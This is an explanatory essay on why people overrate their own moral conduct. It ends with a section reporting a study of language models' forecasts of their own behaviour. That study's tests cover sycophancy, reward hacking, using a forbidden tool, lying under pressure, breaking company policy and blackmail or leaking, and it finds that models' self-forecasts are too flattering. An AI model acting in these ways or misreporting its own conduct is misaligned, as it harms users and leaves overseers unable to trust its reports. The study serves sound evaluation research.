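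The arithmetic test with the faulty computer is evidence against simple self-flattery. Forecasters expected to look at five times as many answers as the test-takers actually did, whereas self-flattery would have led them to predict too few. The forecasters may still have thought themselves more honest than others, because people who took later versions of the test expected others to cheat more than they would themselves.

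### Less evil, if not holier

"More moral than other people" can mean doing more good or doing less harm. Klein and Epley (2016), in *Maybe holier, but definitely less evil, than you*, tested the two separately and found that people more consistently believe they do less harm. According to Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?*, for example, people thought they were less likely than others to steal a $20 tip left for a waiter, but no more likely to return a lost wallet.

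In another experiment described there, one person in each pair divided $10. The researchers told some dividers to keep $9 and others to keep only $1, then asked everyone whether the divider would have done the same if free to choose. Dividers who had to keep $9 were less likely than their partners to think that the selfish split reflected the divider's true character. But dividers who had to give away $9 were no more likely than their partners to think that the generous split did.

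People also predicted that they would feel worse than others after giving away $1 of $6, but no better than others after giving away $5. They thought their most selfish behavior would be less selfish than other people's, but their most generous behavior would be no more generous.

The difference between self and others is probably smaller for good acts than for bad ones, not absent as the press accounts describe it. In its release on the 2017 paper, Chicago Booth's *"Holier than thou" or less evil than you?*, the university calls the differences "much weaker" for ethical actions.

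Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the daffodil study that Epley published with Dunning in 2000. Students in that study thought they were 27 percentage points more likely than their peers to buy a flower for charity, which is a good act rather than the avoidance of a bad one.

Part of the conflict may disappear if people expect their worst behavior, but not their best, to be better than other people's. Suppose a student imagines that she would give between $1 and $5 to a charity, depending on her mood, and that other people would give between nothing and $5. The middle of her range is $3 and the middle of theirs is $2.50, so her average forecast is higher for herself than for her peers, even though she doesn't think she is more generous at her best. This wouldn't explain a gap as large as 27 points, though.

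Klein and Epley's explanation involves both information and motive. People know why they behaved badly, but they usually have to guess at other people's reasons. A driver who cuts someone off knows that he was about to miss his exit, while another driver who does it just looks rude. According to Quartz's *We're wired to believe we're good people*, the sense of superiority disappeared when participants learned about other people's circumstances. A person who merely wanted to feel superior could have ignored those circumstances. People who attribute cynical motives to their own behavior also show a smaller difference between good and bad acts.

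In Klein and Epley's account, people want to keep thinking of themselves as good. Helping an elderly person across the street hardly changes that view, but shoving one out of the way would destroy it. People therefore have more reason to deny that they would do something terrible than to claim that they would do something wonderful.

### Could people be saying what sounds good?

Forecasters might know that they wouldn't give, and say that they would to make a better impression. Milgram's audiences recorded their answers privately, which should have reduced this pressure, and all 110 still said that they would disobey. The arithmetic test is better evidence against this explanation, because forecasters who cared mainly about the researchers' opinion would hardly have said that they would cheat on a third of the problems.

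Paying people for accuracy is a poor way to check whether they believe their forecasts of their own behavior, because the payment can change the behavior too. A student who earns $5 for predicting her donation correctly has a reason to give exactly what she predicted. Payment works better for forecasts about strangers, whose behavior the forecaster can't control. When Fetchenhauer and Dunning paid people for accurate estimates of how many others were trustworthy, the estimates were still too low. That suggests people believed those estimates, but their forecasts of their own donations may still include some polite exaggeration.

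### Candy on Mallorca

Dunning expected the error to depend on culture. People in individualist cultures learn to see behavior as a product of individual will, while people in collectivist cultures such as Japan learn to see it as shaped by roles and obligations to a group. People who see themselves as constrained by others should be less likely to think they are exempt from social pressure.

The four cross-cultural studies in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* support a cultural explanation, since collectivists were generally more accurate about themselves. In the fourth study, the collectivists and individualists came from the same cultural group, and the collectivists still predicted their own behavior better. This makes it less likely that language or national wealth explains the difference.

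Children at a summer school in Mallorca predicted how many candies they would give to other children if asked, and how many other children would give on average. A week later, the researchers asked them to donate. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer candies than they had predicted, while children from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, on average gave as many as they had predicted. Both groups predicted their peers' donations accurately.

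The two groups apparently understood other children equally well and differed only in how they judged themselves. That fits Dunning's view that people understand others well but fail to apply that understanding to themselves, and it suggests that the failure is partly learned.

But the contrast between cultures was mild. Dunning counts Western Europe among the individualist regions, so Spain is collectivist only compared with a country like Britain. Children at a summer school on a Mediterranean island are also an unusual sample of either country, and can't represent adults in Japan.

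Another possible explanation is that some children treated their forecast as a promise, since the same children made the forecast and then faced the request. If Spanish children cared more about keeping their word to the group, they would have given what they had forecast, and their forecasts would look accurate without any special self-knowledge. Greenwald and colleagues' study of voters showed that asking people to forecast their behavior can move it toward the forecast.

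Research on trait ratings also finds cultural differences, though it doesn't compare forecasts with behavior. Tappin and McKay note in *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior* that East Asians are less inclined than Westerners to call themselves superior. The difference depends on the method, and East Asians do tend to rate themselves favorably when asked to compare themselves with the average person.

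It also isn't certain that individualism causes these differences. MindBlog's *Economic inequality is linked to biased self-perception* (2011) describes a study of 1,625 people on five continents in which researchers proposed that economic inequality matters more than whether a culture is individualist or collectivist. Where incomes are very unequal, people may have more to gain from believing they stand out. Countries differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't easily separate the effect of inequality from that of individualism.

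### How a modest person can feel superior

The psychologists Moore and Small, in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment*, explain how unequal information could create the gap without vanity. They start with a person who knows little about others and so guesses that those others are near the middle.

Suppose cashiers sometimes give students too much change, and the students return it nine times out of ten. Before thinking about their own behavior, they would have guessed that people return it five times out of ten. A student's memory of her own behavior is good but imperfect, so she moves her estimate three-quarters of the way from 5 to 9 and guesses that she returns the money 8 times. Her own honesty is also some evidence that other students are honest, but it is weaker because they may not be like her, so she moves her estimate for them only halfway, to 7.

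If every student reasons like this, they will all think they are more honest than their peers, even though none of them is vain and they all underestimate their own honesty.

If the students instead give to street collectors only one time in ten, and again begin with a guess of five, the same reasoning leads each student to estimate 2 for herself and 3 for the others. She then thinks she is less generous than her peers.

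| Behavior | Actual, out of ten | Estimate for oneself | Estimate for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning extra change | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Giving to a street collector | 1 | 2 | 3 |

More generally, let m be the starting guess, A the actual rate, and w and v the shares of the distance from m to A that people move for themselves and for others. Then

S = m + w × (A − m) and P = m + v × (A − m),

where S is the self-forecast and P the peer forecast. People know more about themselves, so w is larger than v, but neither can exceed 1 as long as what people know about themselves is accurate on average. The self-forecast must therefore lie between the peer forecast and the actual rate. It can be above the peer forecast or above the actual rate, but never above both.

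Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, derive w and v from a formal model of quiz scores. The weights depend on three kinds of uncertainty, measured as variances: how easy the quiz is for everyone (s), how much individuals differ (d) and how unreliable a person's sense of their own score is (e). The formulas are w = (s + d)/(s + d + e) and v = s/(s + d + e). With s = 4, d = 2 and e = 2, they give the three-quarters and one-half in the example. The more people differ from one another, the less anyone can learn about others from their own case, and the further apart the two estimates are.

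Moore and Small's experiments support this account. Giving people better information about their own performance increased the better-than-average and worse-than-average effects, while giving them better information about others reduced the effects. The main results also appeared when people compared two other people and knew more about one of them. Unlike vanity, the account explains why most people consider themselves below average at juggling and less likely than others to live past 100.

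### Which forecasting errors it can explain

The table shows whether the self-forecast lies between the other two numbers, as it should if the error comes only from unequal information. The message is the one the Amsterdam students had to write to recruit friends for a harmful study. The figures count both refusing and reporting as good conduct.

| Act | Forecast for others | Self-forecast | Actual | Self-forecast in between? |
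|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miming in front of a class | 43% | 31% | 15% | Yes |
| Dancing in front of a class | 36% | 31% | 8% | Yes |
| Buying a daffodil | 56% | 83% | 43% | No |
| Cooperating in the game | 64% | 84% | 61% | No |
| Voting | 67% | 90% | 61% | No |
| Refusing or reporting the message | 81% | 96% | 24% | No |

The results on embarrassing performances are consistent with unequal information. So are those of the arithmetic test, where people underestimated their own honesty and underestimated other people's even more. But in the studies of generosity, voting and recruiting friends, people predicted they would behave better than their peers and better than they later did, which unequal information can't explain.

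It might do so if the model's assumptions were relaxed. Moore and Healy assume that people's impressions of themselves are accurate on average. If those impressions are too favorable, for example because students mistake good intentions for evidence of what they will do, S can be as high as we like. But then the favorable impressions explain the overestimate, and unequal information only explains why students don't extend it fully to others. Moore and Healy also note that their model doesn't strictly require people to start with the same expectations for themselves and others. To fit the daffodil results this way, students would have to start out expecting at least an 83 percent chance that they would buy one, which assumes the overestimate without explaining it.

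The results from Mallorca also suggest that unequal information isn't the whole explanation. The gap between what children knew about themselves and what they knew about other children was presumably as large in Spain as in Britain, yet only the British children overestimated their own generosity.

However, the same arithmetic can reproduce much of the asymmetry that Klein and Epley found. Almost nobody steals a waiter's tip, so a middling guess about others is far too low, and people who know themselves well will rate themselves above others. Returning a lost wallet is less universal, so a middling guess is closer to the actual rate and the gap should be small. People may therefore believe they are less evil than others partly because bad acts are rare, and partly because they want to avoid seeing themselves as bad. Very rare good deeds would separate these explanations, because unequal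 information should make people think they are *less* likely than others to do them.

### Projecting a favorable view of oneself

A related effect starts with people's predictions about themselves, whether or not those predictions are accurate. People use themselves as a guide to others, which psychologists call social projection, but they don't assume others are exactly like them, so they expect others to be closer to the middle. Heck and Krueger (2016), in *Social Perception of Self-Enhancement Bias and Error*, point out that people who view themselves positively and project in this way will view others less positively, even without deliberately comparing themselves with others.

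If the middle is 50 percent, S is a person's prediction for herself and p is the strength of projection, then her prediction for other people is P = 50 + p × (S − 50). Tappin and McKay found that people's ratings of the average person rose by 0.23 to 0.30 points for each extra point they gave themselves. With p = 0.25, a student who puts her own chance of buying a daffodil at 83 percent would put other people's at 58 percent, while students actually said 56 percent.

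This rule also does fairly well for the miming, predicting 45 percent where students said 43. It does less well for the game (59 against 64) and the vote (60 against 67). Some of its success must be luck, because the 0.25 comes from ratings of traits, not from forecasts. It fails badly for Milgram's audiences, who were certain that they would disobey. The rule predicts they would expect 63 percent of other people to disobey, but they said about 99 percent.

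The rule, like Van Boven and colleagues' dual judgment model, would let people predict others' generosity fairly well without knowing much about them. The jigsaw study is evidence that neither is the whole explanation.

Projection can explain the gap between people's forecasts for themselves and for others, but not why the self-forecast is too high, because projection starts from that forecast.

### How much of the superiority is irrational

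Tappin and McKay wanted to separate the reasonable part of people's feeling of superiority from the rest. They measured how much people's ratings of themselves and of the average person rose with each extra point of a trait's desirability. For moral traits, self-ratings rose by 0.76 points and ratings of the average person by 0.21.

They then calculated how people would rate themselves if they reasoned well from their view of others. Participants' ratings of their own morality were very similar, with an average similarity of 0.85 between an individual's ratings and the group's, where 1 means that a person's own ratings are a fully reliable guide to the group's. If someone's ratings of the average person rise by 0.21, their self-ratings should therefore rise by 0.21 / 0.85, or about 0.25. The defensible gap is 0.04, and Tappin and McKay call the remaining 0.50 irrational.

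| Traits | Similarity to the group | Defensible gap | Irrational gap | People with an irrational gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 90% |
| Competence | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 81% |
| Sociability | 0.52 | 0.27 | none | 50% |

People differ widely in how sociable they say they are, so a sociable person can reasonably expect others to be less so. Almost everyone says they are honest, so people who consider themselves honest have good reason to expect others to say the same. Yet people projected their moral traits onto others no more strongly than their competence, and less strongly than their sociability.

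This result depends on judging accuracy by what other people say about themselves, not by what they do. In the daffodil study, that standard would favor a student who predicted that 80 percent of her classmates would buy one, because 83 percent said they would. But only 43 percent did, so a student who guessed 56 percent was much closer. Tappin and McKay acknowledge that self-ratings may not reflect people's real moral character. Their method shows that most people's judgments of themselves and others are inconsistent, but only observed behavior can show which judgment is wrong.

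The irrational part also did not seem to make people feel better. For morality, it was unrelated to self-esteem (a correlation of −0.02), while for competence and sociability the correlations were 0.30 and 0.25. *The psychological mechanisms of the better-than-average effect* (Ding and Sugiura, 2024) likewise notes that researchers had found no trait that went with the effect in the moral domain. If people inflated their morality to feel good, those who inflated it most should have had higher self-esteem. People who simply rated their own morality highly did have higher self-esteem (0.34), and the link disappears only when the measure includes their view of others.

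### Do people who feel superior behave better?

Tappin and McKay ran two preregistered online studies, each with about 825 participants, to test whether people who feel morally superior have any reason to. They calculated how much of each participant's feeling of moral superiority was irrational, and had participants play games for real money with anonymous partners.

In the first study, each player received 20 cents. One player could send any part of this money to the other, the researchers tripled whatever was sent, and the second player decided how much to return. Players sent about 13 cents on average, which measures trust, and their partners returned about 35 percent, which measures trustworthiness. In the second study, one player had 30 cents and could share it with a partner who had nothing. The average gift was about 10 cents, and half the players split the money equally.

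The feeling of superiority did not predict trust, trustworthiness or fairness, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.04. Tappin and McKay calculated that the results were roughly 8 to 15 times more likely if there was no relationship than if there was one.

Their further analyses suggest why superiority had little relation to giving. People with a better opinion of their own morality gave slightly more (correlations from 0.06 to 0.15), and so did people with a better opinion of others (0.08 to 0.12). Superiority is the difference between the two opinions, so the two effects largely cancel. Participants' opinions of the average person accounted for 64 percent of the variation in their superiority scores, and their opinions of themselves for less than 16 percent.

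Almost everyone has a high opinion of their own morality, so that opinion doesn't distinguish people very well. Someone who feels far more moral than most people is therefore more likely to be unusually cynical about others than unusually impressed with themselves. This also limits what we can learn about self-flattery from the games, because a bias that nearly everyone shares would hardly affect the correlations.

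The players also didn't predict how much they would send, so the studies don't show whether those who felt most superior would have overestimated themselves most. The sums were tiny, though Tappin and McKay cite reviews showing that behavior in such games changes little with the stakes.

Briefly feeling superior may affect people differently from a general belief that they are superior. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* describes experiments in which people behaved more morally after criticizing someone else, and were more willing to help after hearing that they had outperformed others on an unrelated task. These people had just received a reason to feel superior, and may have wanted to live up to that feeling. Tappin and McKay's players had only their usual opinion of themselves, and nothing in the games reminded them of it.

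## What the error leads to, and attempts to correct it

Feeling morally superior didn't predict how generous people were in games played for money. But people who overestimate their own courage seem to judge others by how bravely they imagine they would act themselves.

### Judging people who gave in

None of the women in the real harassing interview refused a question, though most of those who only imagined it predicted that they would. *Double Victimization in the Workplace* (Diekmann, Sillito Walker and colleagues, 2013) examined what women who make this prediction think of someone who answers. In the study, 47 female business students read about Karen, a job candidate who answers three sexually harassing questions from a male interviewer. The students wrote what they would have done in her place, rated their impression of her on a 7-point scale, and said how strongly they would recommend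 her for the job.

Thirty-nine of the 47 students (83 percent) predicted that they would confront the interviewer more than Karen had. The most common prediction, made by 30 percent, was that they would tell him the questions were irrelevant or inappropriate. The researchers ranked 13 possible responses from answering everything to telling him off, and for each step up the ranking, students' impressions of Karen were 0.11 points lower. Students who expected to call the questions inappropriate were six steps above those who expected to answer, so on average they rated Karen about two-thirds of a point lower.

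The correlation is only about −0.3, but it was nearly the same in a second study of 81 older women. The women who predicted more confrontation were also less willing to work with Karen on a project that would affect their own annual evaluation.

These two studies don't show that the forecast causes the harsh judgment. A woman who believes that people should stand up to harassers might both expect to do so and think less of Karen. Some of the women may have predicted their own behavior correctly. But given what happened in the real interview, that can't be true of nearly all of them, so many probably held Karen to a standard they would not have met.

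They may also have been wrong about what she should have done. Diekmann and colleagues cite research showing that reporting harassment often doesn't improve a victim's job or health, and can bring retaliation. Keeping quiet also has a downside, because employers usually act only after someone complains.

The paper's main real-world example is Anita Hill, who testified in 1991 that Supreme Court nominee Clarence Thomas had harassed her years earlier and that she had not confronted him. Polls found that most people didn't believe her. Diekmann and colleagues suggest that many people judged her by asking themselves what they would have done. That is plausible, but people also had other reasons to take sides over a Supreme Court nomination.

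### Passing up help

People who are sure of themselves also turn down help they could use. In the budgeting study that Dunning describes, people thought the savings service would help others but not themselves, though it raised the chances of meeting a budget by about 11 percent. (He probably means percentage points, since he uses "per cent" that way for the jigsaw study.)

Koehler, White and John conclude in *Good Intentions, Optimistic Self-Predictions, and Missed Opportunities* (2010) that people who predict their own behavior from their intentions will make too little use of aids within their control.

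If meeting a budget is worth $200 to someone, raising her chance of meeting it by 11 percentage points is worth $22, so the service is a bargain at $10. Someone who expects no benefit for herself would refuse it at any price, though she might recommend it to a friend.

The same reasoning should apply to good deeds. Someone who is certain she will give to a charity every month has no reason to set up an automatic payment.

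People may also fail to prepare for situations in which they expect to be strong. Diekmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who imagined negotiating with a very competitive opponent expected to compete just as hard, but people who actually faced one became timid and made concessions.

### Forecasts that partly come true

Overly generous predictions can also lead people to behave better. In an experiment by Sherman (1980), which Greenwald and colleagues summarize, 49 percent of people asked to predict their behavior said they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. When later asked to do it, 31 percent of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4 percent of people who had not.

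The forecasts were 18 points too high compared with what the forecasters did, and 45 points too high compared with what people who made no forecast did. Making a forecast removed 27 of the 45 points, or 60 percent of the error, which is why Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". By the same calculation, forecasting removed about two-thirds of the error in Greenwald and colleagues' voting study, but only about a fifth in their study of voter registration. Sherman's 31 percent is the share of people who agreed to collect money, which is easier than spending three hours doing it.

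Later research suggests that Sherman's effect was unusually large. The rise from 4 to 31 percent equals about 1.3 standard deviations. The average effect in Wood and colleagues' review was 0.24, and it fell to 0.15 when they adjusted for studies that researchers had probably run but not published. For acts that benefit others, such as giving blood, the average effect was 0.19. An effect of that size would have raised Sherman's rate from 4 percent to between 5 and 6 percent.

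Other estimates are even lower. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta report an average effect of 0.09 on health behavior in randomized trials, compared with the 0.29 that Wood and colleagues found in a broader set of studies. When Rodrigues and colleagues sorted their trials into Wood and colleagues' categories, the effect on acts that benefit others was 0.05, barely distinguishable from zero. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) updated the Rodrigues review with ten newer studies and found an average effect of 0.06 among more than 100,000 people.

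Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta also cite two large trials, on bowel cancer screening and organ donation, in which the questions had no effect. But those trials asked people how much they would regret not acting. In Wood and colleagues' review, studies that included regret questions had much smaller effects than the others (0.08 against 0.26), possibly because people felt manipulated. The trials are therefore weaker evidence against simply asking people to predict what they will do, the type of question that had the largest effect in that review (0.29).

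It isn't clear why asking people to predict an act makes them more likely to do it. Sherman thought that people who predict an act imagine doing it and later follow the imagined script. Others have suggested that the question brings people's attitudes to mind, or that people feel uncomfortable when they fall short of their own standards. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these explanations.

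These estimates also help interpret the daffodil study, in which the same students forecast and then acted. If the forecast question had an effect between 0.05 and 0.19, about 35 to 41 percent of the students would have bought a daffodil without it, instead of 43 percent. Their forecast for their peers would then have been 15 to 21 points too high, instead of 13. The effect was probably near 0.05, because five weeks passed between the forecast and the chance to buy.

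### Reminding forecasters of what they left out

Diekmann and colleagues thought people forecast badly because they overlook motives that will matter in the real situation. When the researchers asked 18 people what would motivate them in a job interview with a harassing interviewer, only four mentioned getting the job and two mentioned getting along with others.

They then tested a correction on 59 female students. Before learning anything about the harassment, some spent two minutes thinking about how important it would be to get a research job, and others about how important it was to get along with people. All then read about the interview and rated how likely they were to respond in various ways, from 1 (not at all likely) to 5 (extremely likely).

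| Forecast response | No reflection | Thought about getting the job | Thought about getting along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell him it is none of his business | 4.11 | 3.36 | 3.00 |
| Get up and leave | 3.89 | 2.73 | 2.56 |
| Report him to his supervisor | 3.95 | 3.59 | 3.44 |
| Ignore it and do nothing | 1.53 | 1.91 | 1.88 |

Thinking about the job significantly lowered the first two forecasts but not the third, and it didn't significantly raise the fourth. The forecasts became more realistic but remained far too bold. Students who had thought about the job still put their chance of leaving near the middle of the scale, though nobody left the real interview.

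Thinking about the job also made women kinder to Karen. In a study of 52 women, those who had not done the exercise rated her 2.92 out of 7 if she answered the questions and 5.31 if she refused. Those who had done it rated her 4.38 and 5.36. The exercise removed more than half of the penalty for answering, though each of the four groups had only about 13 women. The researchers measured forecasts and judgments in separate studies, so they can't show that the women became kinder because they had become more realistic about themselves. The exercise may simply have made Karen's motive easier to see.

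In the last study, 101 women rated Karen after a writing task. Those who described a time when someone intimidated them at work and they did nothing rated her 3.97, compared with 3.38 for women who recalled nothing and 2.92 for women who described a time they fought back. The significant result comes from comparing the first group with the other two combined. The difference between the first group and the women who recalled nothing could be due to chance, so part of the effect may come from memories of fighting back making people harsher.

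Telling people to put themselves in someone else's shoes could therefore backfire, because they would be predicting their own behavior. Diekmann and colleagues recommend imagining what the other person felt and wanted instead. They also suggest that harassment training should include role-play and a warning about forecasting errors, but they didn't test either.

Bø and Sjåstad tried to correct the opposite error, in which people expect to cheat more than they do. According to Urban, their correction made no difference (d = 0.01) in the second experiment, where the gap between forecast and behavior was 0.72 standard deviations. If they divided the 1,381 participants equally among test-takers, ordinary forecasters and corrected forecasters, the margin of error would be about 0.13 standard deviations, so the correction could have removed at most about a fifth of the gap. This is one intervention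 on one task, but it is a much larger test than any of Diekmann and colleagues' studies.

### Asking what other people would do

Dunning advises spending less time predicting what we will do and asking what other people are likely to do, which in effect replaces the self-forecast with the peer forecast. The table shows how this would change the error, in percentage points, on tasks where researchers have measured both forecasts.

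| Act | Error of the self-forecast | Error after following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in the game | +23 | +3 |
| Buying a daffodil | +40 | +13 |
| Picking up the jigsaw pieces in a group | +67 | +27 |
| Refusing or reporting the message | +73 | +58 |
| Disobeying Milgram's experimenter | +65 | +64 |
| Miming in front of a class | +16 | +28 |

The advice works well for everyday generosity. It barely helps when an authority applies pressure, and it makes forecasts of embarrassing performances less accurate. It would also reduce accuracy on the arithmetic test, where people were even more pessimistic about others than about themselves.

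People can't easily tell in advance which kind of situation they face, but they can sometimes find out what others actually did, which is better than guessing. Dunning ends his article with a proverb about asking the people coming back along the road, and this seems the better version of his advice. For example, a student who learns that 45 percent of last year's class gave to the collection can use that figure instead of relying on her own judgment of her classmates.

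A person who is told how many others behaved a certain way still has to apply that figure to herself, which people resist. Hearing about Milgram's results hardly changed what people predicted they would do themselves. Reading that most people don't cheat made people less cynical, but the researchers measured their views of others, not their predictions of their own behavior.

Using a single figure also means making the same forecast for everyone, even a student who has given every year. Dunning's other suggestion avoids this problem by having someone who knows a little about us make the prediction. The best evidence for any of these corrections is how well such peers did in his voting research, but a few honest answers reveal a lot about whether someone will vote.

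### Forecasting others before making a choice

Thinking about what others do might also change a person's conduct. *Belief Elicitation as Behavioral Design* (Hua, 2025) sets out a preregistered test of this idea. In the first experiment, each participant chooses between 6 units of money and 5. One option gives a partner 5 units and the other gives the partner 1. Participants can click a button to see which is which, or they can take the 6 without knowing whether it hurts the partner.

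Before choosing, some participants will estimate what percentage of earlier participants clicked the button. Others will make this estimate after choosing, and a third group will first estimate something unrelated, such as how much coffee people drink. Hua expects the first group to click more often. A comparison across earlier studies suggested that estimating others' behavior first might cut the share who stay ignorant from 62 to 32 percent, but those studies also differed in other ways.

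In the second experiment, 900 to 1,200 participants will roll a die in private and report the result, with higher numbers paying more. Some will estimate how many people lie, and others will estimate how many tell the truth. Hua predicts that people who estimate before reporting will claim fewer fives and sixes, and that asking how many people tell the truth will reduce lying more than asking how many lie.

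The July 2025 document describes only the design and three small pilots, but its subtitle already states that forecasting others' actions reduces selfish choices. The plan also lets Hua stop collecting data early if the effect looks strong, which makes a false positive more likely.

The die-roll experiment may fail. People in such games usually overestimate how much others lie, so asking them to estimate the number of liars could give them an excuse to lie. If the estimate makes people more honest anyway, Hua points out, many other experiments will have a problem, because they measure participants' behavior after asking them to predict other people's, and the question may be changing what participants do.

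## AI systems forecasting their own conduct

Researchers can put the same questions to a language model. They can ask how often it would give in to pressure and how often AI assistants in general would, then apply the pressure and count how often the model gives in. A student in a study is asked to donate to a charity once, but researchers can put a model in the same kind of situation hundreds of times. They can therefore compare a model's forecast with its own conduct instead of relying on a group average.

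In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a much larger comparison of this kind than earlier researchers had. The models' forecasts of their own conduct were too flattering, as people's often are. But a model's forecast about itself predicted other models' conduct almost as well as its own.

### Nine tests and twelve model entries

One of the tests measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. A model answers a multiple-choice exam question, and the user then insists that a different option is correct. Blandfort and Pawar counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer. They used 20 questions from each of 57 school and university subjects, so each model has a separate rate for each subject.

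The other eight tests cover different kinds of conduct:

- Two more use the exam questions. One counts correct answers, and the other counts how often a model picks an option it believes is wrong because that option earns more points (reward hacking).
- One checks whether decisions about loans, jobs or parole change with the applicant's age, race or sex.
- One puts a model under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool, and another pressures it to assert something it otherwise treats as false.
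- Two make the model an airline's customer-service agent. They count how often it makes a change that company policy forbids, and how often it hands the customer over to a human.
- One uses scenarios from the AI company Anthropic in which a model can blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die.

The twelve entries are six small or medium-sized models, plus three of the companies' stronger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) entered twice each, with and without reasoning before they reply. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model, "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" behave in a given way. This is close to what Manski recommended for people, because the model answers with a frequency and doesn't have to round a likely yes up to a yes.

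### How they scored a forecast

The main score is the correlation between a model's forecast rates and its measured rates across a test's conditions. In the sycophancy test, it measures how well the model distinguishes subjects on which it often gives in from those on which it rarely does. A model that forecasts a rate of zero for every subject scores zero. The score measures discrimination between situations, whereas the human studies measured discrimination between people.

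The second score is the forecast bias. Most of the tests count bad conduct, so a negative score usually means the forecast was too flattering.

Correlations have to be read against a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could reach. If a model's true rate of giving in on some subject is 30 percent, a rate measured from 20 questions will typically be off by about 10 points through chance alone. If the true rates also differ between subjects by about 10 points, half of the variation in the measured rates is noise, and a forecaster who knew every true rate would reach a correlation of only about 0.71. Blandfort and Pawar left out any combination of model and test with a ceiling below that level.

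They also chose the wording of their questions using one part of the data and scored the final versions once on another part. Before scoring, they wrote down 13 expected results. Nine held as written, one held partly and three failed.

### The model itself and AI agents in general

The table gives the average correlation with a model's behavior for each kind of forecast.

| What the forecaster received | Who the forecast was about | Correlation |
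|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | Capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model itself | 0.19 |
| The same rates, given to a different model | The model under test | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | Capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
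| The exact test questions, given to the other models | Each of those models itself | 0.35 |
| No question asked: the other models' measured behavior | (none) | 0.53 |

When a model hadn't seen the exact questions, its forecast of its own behavior was almost useless for predicting where it would misbehave. Seeing them helped, but when the model saw the same questions and forecast the behavior of AI agents in general, that forecast predicted its own behavior about as well. This general forecast, the closest thing to a forecast about peers, did better by 0.03, though the uncertainty allows for the self-forecast to be better by at most about 0.03.

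The 0.35 correlation for the other models' answers makes self-knowledge look worse than it is, because it comes from averaging several models' forecasts, which cancels some of the noise in each one. Comparing single models is fairer. Each model's forecasts correlated 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with another model's, an advantage of only 0.02.

When models read a list of measured rates and forecast the remaining ones, they did as well with another model's list (0.25) as with their own (0.24). In a smaller experiment, six models forecast their own and one another's exam results, with each model identified by name. Llama 3.3 70B's forecasts of its own results had a correlation of 0.07 with the actual results, while the other five models' forecasts of Llama's results had correlations between 0.29 and 0.50.

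One possible defense is that there was little for a model to know. If all models find the same subjects hard, a model can't have much private information about where it will fail. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each behavior is specific to one model as

1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. With r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, for example, about 44 percent would be specific to the model. They found a share of about 4 percent for exam accuracy and 10 percent for reward hacking, so the lack of self-knowledge there means little. But the share was about 97 percent for breaking the airline's rules, and the models' self-forecasts failed there too (0.01 from a description, 0.11 with the opening of each case). That test had only seven conditions per model, though, and a model that sees only the opening of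 a long conversation may simply be unable to foresee how it will go.

AI models may have a little knowledge specific to themselves. Self-forecasts made with the exact questions slightly improved predictions of a model's behavior beyond what other models' behavior already predicted (a partial correlation of 0.12), though some of that could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge. Self-forecasts made without the questions added nothing reliable.

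### The flattering shift

The word "you" added almost no information about the model, but it changed the level of the forecasts. On the six tests where a high rate means bad conduct, models forecast rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and 9 points lower after seeing the exact questions.

The next table reverses the signs so that a positive number means the model forecast better conduct than it showed, as in the tables for people. The models made their forecasts from descriptions alone.

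| Test | Error, about itself | Error, about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a user | +8 | −5 |
| Reward hacking | +2 | −31 |
| Breaking airline policy | +12 | +5 |
| Using a forbidden tool | +42 | +35 |
| Lying under pressure | +34 | +19 |
| Blackmail, leaks and letting someone die | +33 | +17 |

Every self-forecast was too flattering on average, and the generic forecast was closer in five of the six tests. The exception was reward hacking, which resembles the human results on cheating, where people were far too cynical about others. The generic forecasts err in both directions, so their average bias is smaller than their typical error. Across all nine tests, the average error, ignoring direction, was 25 points for the bare self-forecast and 27 for the generic one. Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic-agent question as less biased. This holds for an average over many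 tests, but on any one test the answer can be just as far off.

Asking about the model itself raised the forecast by 7 points for exam accuracy, where a high rate is to a model's credit. The shift is therefore not only a tendency to give low numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final data, so it is less secure than the results they had predicted. They also scored only models that misbehaved at least sometimes. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never chose blackmail or the other harmful acts in any of the 24 conditions, so a forecast of zero was correct for them.

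Much of the shift comes from answers of exactly zero. In a check on six models, 72 percent of answers were zero when the question was about "you", compared with 49 percent when an otherwise identical question was about a generic assistant. Blandfort and Pawar interpret the answers about "you" as statements of policy ("I would not") and the answers about a generic assistant as estimates of frequency. People may do something similar. A student who says she would never shock a stranger may be stating a rule rather than estimating a probability.

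Describing the bad conduct more explicitly pushed the forecasts further toward zero. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite forecast that it would take the reward-hacking option 75 percent of the time on average, but its forecast fell to zero when the description spelled out that this meant choosing the wrong answer for points. To check whether models were withholding accurate forecasts, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a survey method for embarrassing topics, in which respondents say only how many acts on a list they would commit. Comparing answers for lists with and without the sensitive act gives an estimate of how often respondents would commit it, without any single answer revealing this. The estimates did not correlate with the models' behavior (0.00).

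### Stronger models

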